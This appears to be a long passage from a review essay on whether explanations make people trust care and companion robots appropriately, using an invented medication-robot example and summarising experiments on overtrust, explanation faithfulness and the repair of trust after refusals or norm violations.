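- (b) she would be justified in believing (a), if she came to believe it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague, but it includes moral requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody wrote fairness into the specification. Condition (b) oddly implies that a new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who doesn't. It seems clearer to say that the system is equally trustworthy for both, but only the engineer has good grounds for trusting it.

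Still, explanations can help to meet condition (b). Kästner and colleagues argue that accurate explanations help people to understand a system, and so help to justify their beliefs about how well it works. This is a claim about what people are entitled to believe, so an experiment in which explanations left trust unchanged wouldn't refute it. Designers also have more influence over justification than over trust itself, which depends on advertising, past experience and what a person's friends think. But Kästner and colleagues leave open which explanations provide justification, and under what conditions.

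### Is a good record enough?

Someone might object that a robot with a long record of good behaviour deserves trust without any explanation. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, discuss a similar theory, Durán and Jongsma's *computational reliabilism*. According to this theory, people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. A doctor could gather evidence of reliability by comparing the system's diagnoses with her own. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability does not contribute to a user's trust in an AI system. They think it may contribute to the *public's* trust in a system and its user as a pair, such as a diagnostic program and the doctor who works with it.

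Baum and colleagues take the opposite view of moral decisions. They argue that good ethical programming alone can't justify trust, because a robot with incomplete information will sometimes act wrongly, and people who see this won't know why. They want explanations even from systems that behave as well as is logically possible. If people can't understand the reasons for such a system's decisions, they argue, nobody can in good conscience promote it in many areas where it might help. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. A regulator who had only the test results would have thought the cars were cleaner than they were.

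A good record is probably stronger evidence for performance trust than for moral trust. The patient's later course often shows whether a diagnosis was right, but outcomes don't settle moral decisions in this way, and the gravest moral decisions are rare. Suppose Annie's robot has responded sensibly all forty times she refused a painkiller. That record may be equally consistent with a robot that considers how severe the risk is and one that treats every drug as a painkiller. The two would act differently only when she refused a heart drug, and by then it may be too late to find out which one she has. A faithful explanation can reveal the difference in advance, because it lets her family work out what the robot would do with a drug that is more dangerous to refuse, though an unfaithful explanation could hide it.

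### When is an explanation evidence?

Suppose Annie's daughter thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the robot's ethics are sound. For simplicity, she assumes that they are either sound or unsound. She asks about a decision and hears a good-sounding explanation. If sound and unsound robots both produce one 90% of the time, her probability afterwards should be

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6.

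The explanation may have impressed her, but it has given her no reason to change her mind.

Now suppose an inspector checks explanations against the log, and passes only those that sound good and that the log supports. A sound robot still passes 90% of the time, but an unsound one now passes only 30% of the time, because many of its good-sounding answers are unfaithful. If the explanation passes, the daughter's probability should rise to

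(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

| What she learns | How often with a sound robot | How often with an unsound robot | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave a good-sounding explanation | 90% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Its explanation passed the check | 90% | 30% | 0.82 |
| Its explanation failed the check | 10% | 70% | 0.18 |

An explanation is therefore evidence that a robot is sound only to the extent that an unsound robot would struggle to produce it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the rate for sound robots to the rate for unsound ones, which is 1 without the check and 3 with it. If a developer makes every robot's explanations more fluent, so that both rates rise from 90% to 99%, the ratio is still 1 and the explanations still don't help listeners tell sound robots from unsound ones.

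The last row of the table shows why the explainability-trust hypothesis can't be a general truth about reasonable people. Before the check, the daughter should expect a pass with probability 0.66 and a failure with probability 0.34. The average of her two possible later probabilities, weighted by these chances, is exactly 0.6, the same as her probability before the check. She can't reasonably expect the check to increase her trust, because if one result would raise it, the other would lower it. As calibrated trust requires, her probability will end up higher on average if the robot is sound (about 0.75) than if it is unsound (about 0.37).

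Ferrario and Loi describe a similar idea from Jacovi and colleagues, who call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An experimenter could test for this by making the system less trustworthy and seeing whether people's trust falls. The daughter's trust would fail that test if she believed every good-sounding explanation. Ferrario and Loi add that trust can pass this test and still be at the wrong level, since it may fall when the system becomes less trustworthy but remain too high throughout.

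The figure of 30% depends on which decisions the inspector looks at. A robot with a bad rule for heart drugs may still give true and sensible explanations of its decisions about painkillers, so it could pass any number of checks on those. If a second check were independent of the first, passing it would raise the daughter's confidence from 0.82 to about 0.93. But a second check on painkillers is hardly independent, and she would learn much more from a simulated refusal of a heart drug.

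The daughter also has to trust the people who do the checking. Duenser and Douglas warn that explanations can mislead, sometimes intentionally, and a manufacturer could tamper with a log too. Suppose she thinks there is a one in four chance that the log is worthless, in which case an unsound robot would pass 90% of the time. An unsound robot's overall pass rate is then 45%, and a pass raises her probability that the robot is sound to only 0.75.

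How sure she needs to be that the robot is sound depends on the task she gives it. A probability of 0.82 means odds of 4.5 to 1, so it makes sense to hand over a task if the loss from an unsound robot would be less than 4.5 times the gain from a sound one. The loss might be under that limit for reminders about painkillers but over it for decisions about heart drugs.

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the changes doesn't depend on the exact figures. People also rarely trust by calculation, and Baier, in *Trust*, describes the belief in another's good will and competence as usually implicit. But someone who becomes more confident after an explanation that any robot could have given has made a mistake, whether or not she thinks in probabilities.

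### Does someone who checks still trust?

The daughter has now gained confidence by checking, but if she reads the log every evening, it seems odd to say that she trusts the robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses whether someone who monitors another person beyond a certain point has stopped trusting them. Ferrario and Loi draw on accounts that define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. If those accounts are right, transparency might only give people a better way to do without trust.

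Being able to check on a robot doesn't prevent a person from trusting it. One definition of trust mentioned earlier, which Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, credit to Mayer and colleagues, applies whether or not the person could monitor the other party. The objection applies only if the daughter keeps opening the log, and she could have access to it for years without ever opening it.

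But checking a robot at first can justify trusting it later without checking. During the first month, the daughter might compare every explanation with the log and test the robot on imagined refusals of different drugs. If the results are good, she can stop. She is then vulnerable to the robot's decisions and isn't monitoring them, so she trusts it even on the strictest account, and the earlier results give her good grounds to do so.

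Ferrario and Loi build this sequence into their definition, which holds that explainability fosters trust if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads the person to monitor the system less. Because they separate the level of monitoring from the level of justification, their account can distinguish a daughter who stops checking the log because of what she found from one who stops because she is bored, even though the two would look the same to an observer.

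Baier is more worried about checking. She writes that trust is a fragile plant that "may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were healthy beforehand. She suggests that it may be wiser to test a relationship only where some distrust already exists, although she calls this a very risky bet on the justice of the whole system of trust. Part of her worry doesn't apply to robots, because a robot can't resent an inspection as a husband might if he found his wife reading his letters. But Annie could resent an inspection of the robot's log, because it contains a record of her life at home and she may not want her daughter to read it every evening.

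A person can also check only some of a robot's decisions. Visser and colleagues describe research that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can have a good deal of both, taking the opportunities a relationship offers while monitoring its risks. They note that few studies have tested this view, but it would be sensible to treat Annie's robot this way, leaving the painkillers to it and checking every decision about heart drugs.

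Past checks can stop justifying trust, though, because a software update can change a robot's principles overnight, while people's characters usually change slowly. The daughter's first month of checks applied only to the version she tested. Someone has to repeat at least some of those checks after each update, but it doesn't have to be the daughter. Ferrario and Loi observe that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the people who use AI *not* to trust the AI completely. In Annie's case, the nurse could review a sample of the robot's decisions after every update, and Annie and her daughter wouldn't need to read the log unless the nurse found a problem.

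## Do explanations make people trust robots, and trust them rightly?

Annie's daughter reasoned carefully, changing her mind only as far as each explanation justified. Real people may be less careful. Many experimenters have measured whether explanations raise people's trust in a system, but fewer have checked whether the system deserved the extra trust.

### A weak average across 90 studies

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305, and excluded those that didn't report the statistics they needed. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

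Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results. The scale they use counts anything between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Suppose an experimenter gives explanations to half of a large group, and they have an effect of this size. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who got explanations will trust the system more than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

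The results also varied a good deal between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in a similar new study would probably lie between 0 and 0.4. Adding explanations to Annie's robot might therefore increase trust by a fair amount or not at all.

Some of the variation may come from the people involved. Visser and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, in which a person's expertise and personality predicted their trust in AI. Trust can also depend on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints, with a detailed explanation of the calculation. The residents appreciated the detail, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company.

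Atf and Lewis define trust as a person's confidence in a system and ability to predict it, leaving out the emotional side. This is close to performance trust, so the meta-analysis has little bearing on whether people think a robot is sincere or ethical. The definition also covers "Trust Empowerment", giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide, and "Trust Enforcement", selecting information to make them trust. A company that persuaded its customers to trust a bad product could therefore add to the correlation. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

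A correlation between explainability and trust doesn't show that explanations cause trust. When survey respondents rate how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling who gets an explanation.

### Watching a robot choose what to do

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether a live display of a robot's decisions helps people understand the robot. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that roams looking for humans. It has six drives with different priorities, including protecting its motors, avoiding obstacles and sleeping to save its battery, and its sensor readings determine which drive takes control. The display shows these drives as a diagram and highlights the active ones. It represents the robot's choices faithfully but doesn't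 explain them in sentences.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and 23 of them also saw the display. In the second, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, 27 of them with the display switched on. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the accuracy of these descriptions from 0 to 6, without knowing who had seen the display.

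| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, online video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, online video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, in person | 50% | 89% |

The display nearly doubled the scores, but only to a little over half marks. Even some people with science degrees believed R5 was making a 3D map or looking for certain colours.

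People didn't always judge their own understanding accurately. In the online experiment, about two-thirds of those without the display said they understood the robot's objective, but their descriptions of it scored less than a third of the available marks. The display made people's descriptions much more accurate but didn't significantly change how many said they understood. An experimenter who had only asked people whether they understood would have concluded that the display didn't work.

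In an earlier position paper, *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) worried that transparency could make a companion robot less useful. If Annie could see how her robot worked, she might think it less intelligent and get less comfort from its company. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, because the display had no significant effect on how intelligent people thought R5 was. In the online experiment, it even raised the share of people who said the robot was thinking from 36% to 65%, which surprised the researchers. The difference was smaller in person and could have been due to chance.

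The two experiments support the claim that transparency improves understanding, but they leave open whether understanding produces trust, because neither reports a measure of trust. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) introduces a questionnaire, in English, German and Italian, about how transparent people find a robot's behaviour. According to the paper, the transparency designers build in doesn't produce an equivalent impression in users. Making a robot more predictable, for example, affects more than how predictable it seems.

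### Which explanations did people trust?

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured trust using a robot that opens medicine bottles. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people who wore a glove with force sensors. It used two components to choose its next action. A *symbolic planner* had learned which sequences of steps, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A *haptic model*, a neural network, predicted the next step from the forces on the robot's gripper.

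The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with the planner alone, with the haptic model alone, and with both combined. The combination worked significantly better than either component. The two components did not differ significantly overall, but the haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the hardest lock, which requires pinching the lid at specific points.

Edmonds and colleagues then showed 150 people a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing. They randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group saw only the videos, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new video without any explanation and predicted the robot's next actions.

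| Explanation | Trust compared with no explanation | Predictions compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Live diagram of the planner's steps | higher | better |
| Live picture of the forces on the gripper | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both live displays | higher | better |
| Text summary after the video | no significant difference | better |

The planner's steps seem to have raised trust. Seeing the forces had no measurable effect on trust, even though they were vital for opening the hardest bottle. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that foster the most trust needn't be the ones that contribute most to performance. A company that chose its explanations by how much trust they produced might therefore show people the planner's steps and leave out the forces needed to open a difficult bottle.

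The text summary improved people's predictions without increasing their trust. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, on the grounds that people trust a machine more if they believe it is competent and can predict what it will do. But people can also predict failures. If Annie's pill dispenser jams every morning, she will expect it to jam and won't trust it. Prediction makes more sense as a measure of understanding, and by that measure the summary helped people understand the robot.

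The evidence about prediction is also stronger than the evidence about trust. Five groups make ten pairs, and comparing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require it to be below 0.005. The two live displays that included the planner's steps meet this threshold for prediction, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004. None of the differences in trust meets it, as their p-values are between 0.019 and 0.030.

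An increase in trust may not last. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation initially affected how much people trusted a robot's behaviour, but after several trials, people who had received it trusted the robot just as much as those who hadn't. A method that had participants do two tasks at once revealed how their trust had changed, but their survey answers didn't. This is a problem for research that relies on surveys, as most of the studies in the meta-analysis did.

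### Telling people more, or giving them a veto

An explanation tells people about a robot's decision but doesn't let them change it. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) compared giving people information with giving them control. They asked 200 people to imagine being the client in a session with a human coach and a robot assistant. The robot, an animated figure on a screen, had analysed data from the client's activity tracker and calendar. It told the coach what it had inferred, including that a "date night" might have involved intimate activity.

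Each participant watched four videos that differed in three ways. The robot either told the client beforehand what it had inferred or listed only the kinds of data it had collected (transparency). It either asked the client's permission before sharing anything or did not (user control). It either spoke up in the session unprompted or waited for the coach to ask (proactivity). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot and how appropriately it treated the client's privacy.

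| Transparency | User control | Proactivity | Privacy rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| High | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Giving people control made the biggest difference. On average, asking permission raised trust by about 0.6 points and the privacy rating by about 1.6. Nilgar and colleagues conclude that informing people isn't enough if they have no control.

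However, their experiment can't separate the effects of transparency and proactivity, as they acknowledge, because it used only four of the eight possible combinations of the three features. Without user control, the more transparent robot was also the less proactive one, and with user control it was the more proactive one. If the three effects add together, the ratings imply that transparency raised trust by about a quarter of a point and proactivity by about a tenth. So transparency may have helped a little. It may also have raised trust less than it usually would, because it revealed that the robot had been drawing conclusions about people's sex lives.

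The gain from control has more than one possible explanation. People may have trusted the robot more because asking permission made it seem more respectful. Or they may have felt safer because they could stop it from sharing something embarrassing. In that case, the veto reduced their need for trust, and the survey may have recorded their comfort as trust.

### Trust that a robot hasn't earned

To find out whether extra trust is deserved, an experimenter needs to know when the system is right. Atf and Lewis mention an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues on a language model for combating misinformation about COVID-19. Explanations increased people's trust in the model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis see a danger that people will over-rely on incorrect information. But when the model correctly labels a false claim as false, the extra trust is well placed.

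Another approach is to vary the quality of the explanation. A *placebic* explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information. For example, Annie's robot might tell her, "I notified the nurse because my assessment showed that notifying the nurse was appropriate." *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between real and placebic explanations. If people trust a system equally with either kind, their trust can't depend on the explanation's content. But the study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

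More experiments of this kind would help. Sperrle and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that compared different designs for AI systems or their explanations. Only two varied how accurately an explanation represented the system. Seventeen included explanations, but only three of these measured whether people trusted the explanation itself. The systems were often recommendation tools and social feeds, where a mistake matters much less than it would with Annie's heart drug.

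People may also trust a robot because of how it behaves towards them. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, asked 80 students to work with a robot dog. Each student and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help the student decipher a code. The dog found useful cubes for half of the students, and mostly found useless ones or none for the other half. Within each half, the dog was either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't respond.

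The students then solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. The dog indicated an answer before the student chose one, and the dog's answer was wrong on five of the nine puzzles. Manor and colleagues counted how often students picked the same wrong answer as the dog. Students whose dog had searched badly but attentively followed its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had searched well. Students whose dog had searched badly and inattentively followed its wrong answers less often. The trust questionnaire showed the same pattern more clearly. In interviews, 68% of the students with the bad but attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, while 70% of those with the bad and inattentive dog expressed low trust. One student explained, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time."

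Some of the matching answers may have been the students' own mistakes, since the later puzzles were hard. But Manor and colleagues assigned students to the groups at random, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain why the groups differed. The dog's attentiveness made students more willing to follow it, though being attentive did not affect its ability to solve puzzles.

Manor and colleagues think this could be useful. They suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean and gesture towards workers to keep their trust despite occasional errors. That may be reasonable if the errors are minor and workers would otherwise abandon a good machine. For Annie it would be dangerous, because a robot that follows her from room to room and celebrates when she finishes the crossword could keep her trust after giving her bad advice about her tablets.

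The experiment didn't vary explanations, but it suggests a problem for experiments that do. A robot that explains itself also appears to pay attention to its listener, so a friendly spoken explanation might raise trust even if nobody takes in its content. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to compare real explanations with placebic ones given in the same friendly voice.

### When more trust leads to worse decisions

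An invented example shows how explanations can increase trust and make decisions worse. Suppose a nurse cares for many patients who have robots like Annie's. Whenever a patient refuses a drug, the robot recommends either a visit or a later reminder, and the nurse decides whether to follow the recommendation. The robot is correct in 80 of 100 cases. The nurse responds appropriately if she follows a correct recommendation or overrules a wrong one.

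| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she follows (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations she follows (out of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All recommendations she follows | 78 | 94 |
| Wrong recommendations she overrules | 12 | 2 |
| Appropriate responses | 82 | 78 |

With the explanations, she accepts 94 of the robot's recommendations instead of 78, and a survey would probably find that she trusts it more. But she responds appropriately only 78 times, down from 82. If she accepted every recommendation without thinking, she would respond appropriately 80 times.

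The explanations have made her much worse at spotting the robot's mistakes. Without them, she followed 87.5% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With them, she follows 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. This could happen if the explanations sounded equally good for right and wrong recommendations, and so gave her no evidence about which were right.

She now wrongly overrules the robot 6 fewer times and wrongly follows it 10 more times. This is worth it only if wrongly overruling the robot does at least 1.7 times as much harm, on average, as wrongly following it.

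Better explanations might lead her to follow 78 right recommendations and only 4 wrong ones. The number she accepted would rise only from 78 to 82, but the number she responded to appropriately would rise from 82 to 94. A manufacturer that judged explanations by how often nurses followed the robot would choose the harmful explanations over these.

### Remedies for over-trust

Visser and colleagues observe that research on explanations has concentrated on preventing *disuse*, or too little reliance, and has neglected *overtrust*. To reduce overtrust, they pass on recommendations from research on human-robot teams: showing people examples of the robot's failures, telling them its performance history and limitations, and alerting them when an error is likely.

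A general warning may not be enough. Before both tasks, Manor and colleagues told all their students that the robot dog was still in training and might make mistakes, but its attentiveness still influenced them. Because every student heard the warning, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

Specific information has done better. Companies often promote robots with videos that don't reveal whether the footage is computer-generated or whether a person is controlling the robot remotely. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports a large experiment in six countries that added simple, factual disclosures about this. The disclosures made people better at telling what was real and whether the robot was acting autonomously. They also made people's estimates of what robots can do more accurate. The main cost falls on companies whose robots look less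 impressive as a result. (Manor's robot dog would have needed such a disclosure itself, because a hidden researcher was controlling it.)

Teaching people how a robot works can help too. In an experiment reported in *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, 2021), programming a robot with a visual tool improved people's understanding of its control system. People who knew more were significantly better at achieving the goal of their interaction with the robot. Learning this takes time and effort, which a nurse may be able to spare more easily than Annie.

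Giving people a veto, as Nilgar and colleagues did, can limit the harm that results from a mistaken opinion of the robot, though it doesn't correct the opinion. But the robot has to interrupt people to ask for permission. Half of the participants wanted it to ask both before and during the session, and nearly all the rest wanted it to ask only beforehand. Nilgar and colleagues cite experts on voice assistants who warn that badly designed requests for spoken consent can undermine informed consent. If Annie's robot asks her twenty times a day, she may start saying yes without listening.

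A robot could also say how confident it is. Suppose the nurse's robot labels 60 of its 100 recommendations as confident, and is right in 57 of those but only 23 of the other 40. The nurse follows the 60, investigates the 40, and decides 32 of those correctly. She then makes 89 right decisions, compared with 82 originally, but has to investigate 40 cases. If the labels are worthless and the robot is right 80% of the time in both groups, she makes only 80 right decisions and has investigated 40 cases for nothing. So someone has to check the robot's confidence against its record before the nurse relies on it. Even with accurate labels, she still wouldn't know whether the robot's 1% limit is right for Annie.

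The nurse could also decide before she sees the recommendation, whereas Manor's students could answer only after the dog had indicated its choice. Suppose the nurse is right in 75 of 100 cases on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the robot's. They will both be right in 60 cases, both be wrong in 5, and disagree in 35. If she investigates every disagreement and settles 28 of them correctly, she will make 88 right decisions.

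This method doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its own reliability, but it takes more of the nurse's time, because she has to judge all 100 cases herself and then investigate 35 of them. It also can't catch the 5 mistakes that she and the robot share, and there will be more of those if the same things mislead them both, such as a patient who hides symptoms. Committing to an answer first might also make her too attached to it. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 finding that operators didn't use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so a nurse who has become surer of her own judgment might overrule the robot when it is right. She could reduce the work by deciding first only about heart drugs and other cases where a mistake would be serious, as long as the robot can reliably identify those cases.

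## What happens to trust when a robot refuses a request or breaks a norm?

The nurse can often find out later whether her robot's recommendation was right. Trust is harder to keep in moral conflicts, because a robot can do exactly what its designers intended and still displease someone. When Annie refuses her tablet, each of her robot's three options breaks at least one of its principles. Annie may feel wronged if she asks the robot not to tell the nurse and it refuses, while her daughter may feel that it has neglected Annie if it keeps the secret. Better sensors couldn't prevent both complaints, because neither is about an error.

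Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, note that most research on how robots lose and regain trust concerns errors and poor performance. By contrast, in their example, people may distrust a security robot that patrols a car park even if it works perfectly, because its purpose puts security ahead of their privacy. Some experimenters have studied deliberate choices, but often with robots that acted selfishly or broke promises. Kox and colleagues think this is unrealistic, since robots have no greed. They think a robot is more likely to upset people by putting one value ahead of another.

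People may also expect different choices from robots than from humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported two online experiments with 316 participants, who expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. In both Japan and the United States, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found greater blame for robots that failed to intervene in moral dilemmas. So a designer who programs a robot to do what a good nurse would do can't assume that people will react to it as they would to the nurse.

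### Blaming the act but crediting the robot

A robot that has to break a norm can justify its action by naming the norm or value it was upholding. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, tested whether this helps repair trust. They compared such justifications with explanations that don't name the norm or value, in three experiments with 3,596 participants in total.

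Justifications reduced people's moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did. This held even when the robot's action went against the participant's own moral view. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act while still crediting it with a general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

People can think a decision was wrong and still trust whoever made it. A family may think a doctor was wrong to stop a treatment and still want her to make the next decision, because her reasons showed that she had considered what they care about. A true justification can likewise show Annie that the robot considered her wishes, even if she still thinks it chose wrongly.

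The justification helped even though it changed nothing about what happened, so people seem to care about a robot's reasons as well as its outcomes. This suggests a limit to the claim by Hidalgo and colleagues, whom Kox and colleagues cite, that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

A justification shouldn't always increase trust in a robot. If the robot told Annie, "I told your insurer because the company's income matters more than your privacy," it would also be naming a value, but she ought to trust it less. Even if she admired the robot's reasoning, she could disagree with its conclusion and not want it to decide for her.

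An earlier experiment, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), used a robot that answered questions by citing its own rules. When asked why it hadn't left a shop with everything, it could answer that this would have broken the rule against leaving with things it hadn't bought. People trusted this robot significantly more than one that gave only surface answers (p = 0.004). The trust question was about the robot's ability "to obey norms in a principled way", so the result concerns moral trust rather than trust in its shopping skill.

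But not every experiment has found that a robot's reasons matter. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways, as serving itself, serving others, or being the good, logical or normal thing to do. When people watched the robot on video, the reason it gave had no significant effect on how they judged it. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for one type of behaviour if it called the behaviour normal, but the reason still made no significant difference to trust.

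This result is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from justifications, since "it was the good thing to do" appeals to a value much more than "it was the logical thing to do" does. Perhaps "good" is too vague to have that benefit. A useful justification would tell Annie whether the robot was protecting her health or her privacy.

### What people miss when a robot doesn't justify itself

Delphi is a language model trained to answer moral questions. In one experiment, participants questioned it through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy, but faulted it for not justifying its answers. They were also hesitant to rely on such systems in future, so rating a system as trustworthy doesn't mean people are ready to let it make their decisions. Neither version gave justifications, so the experiment can't show whether adding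 them would have removed the hesitation.

Military personnel face this question when an AI system offers them moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, compared reactions to a robot adviser and a human one. People often doubted the robot's moral understanding even when its advice matched their own view. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Those who followed the advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

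These participants accepted the robot's conclusion but denied that it was competent to reach it, which is the reverse of what Phillips and Malle describe. Both findings may be right, because people may be more willing to credit a robot's judgment when they are evaluating something it has already done than when they must make a serious decision themselves and take responsibility for it. If so, a justification that restores Annie's opinion of her robot might still not persuade the nurse to let a robot decide about heart drugs.

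### A robot that says it can't come

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked people's trust before and after a robot refused a request. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes. Each player searched a building with a robot teammate and could put out some fires alone, but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the player called the robot and it didn't come. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, the robot really was helping someone evacuate, out of the player's sight. It came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

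At several points, the game asked players how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Share of lost trust regained | 51% | 98% |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. Its benefit appeared later, as the robot resumed helping. Webb and colleagues suggest that players first reacted emotionally to the refusal and only afterwards thought about the reason. An experimenter who measured trust only once, straight after the refusal, would have concluded that giving a reason was useless. Rosenthal and Carter's explanation had an early effect that disappeared after several trials, so a single measurement can miss either a delayed effect or the fading of an early one.

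The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026), but each group had only 19 players, so a few unusual ones could have changed it. The players also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points among those who read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who got a reason. These falls are too similar to show that the groups differed, although Webb and colleagues count them in favour of the explanation because only the larger one was statistically significant.

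The two messages also differed in several ways. "I'm busy" is curt, whereas the longer message is polite, implies that the robot will come later, and reveals that a person's safety is at stake. This last detail works as a justification even though the message doesn't state the rule that people come before fires. Any of these features could have helped. To isolate the effect of the moral reason, an experimenter could compare the longer message with an equally polite one about a low battery.

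### Errors are easier to forgive than choices

Kox and colleagues compared a robot's mistakes with its deliberate choices. Participants in a simulated military mission followed a partner, either a robot or a virtual human, that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Participants repeatedly rated the partner's ability, benevolence (concern for their welfare) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles).

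Admitting an error repaired all three ratings, while explaining the choice repaired only the rating of ability. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

This result partly agrees with Phillips and Malle, because people again credited competence in an agent whose decision they disliked. But "I put the mission first" is a justification, because it names the value behind the action, and it didn't restore moral trust. One likely reason is that the partner had exposed the participants themselves to danger. Someone who hears about Annie's case may accept more readily than Annie does that her health came before her privacy. Participants may also have thought the mission wasn't worth the risk. In that case, the justification would have made clear to them what they objected to, and their moral trust should have stayed low.

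A robot can repair trust with actions as well as words. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Breaches of integrity damaged moral trust more, failures of competence affected performance trust, and denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* also compares explanation and silence, and favours compensation. Annie's robot can't undo its call to the nurse, but it could offer to let her speak to the nurse herself, or ask what she would like kept private next time. Either would give her something useful even if she rejected its reasons.

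Trust is harder to repair after repeated violations. In an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that none of these strategies fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Robert warns that people may start to work around such a robot. Esterwood advises that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust.

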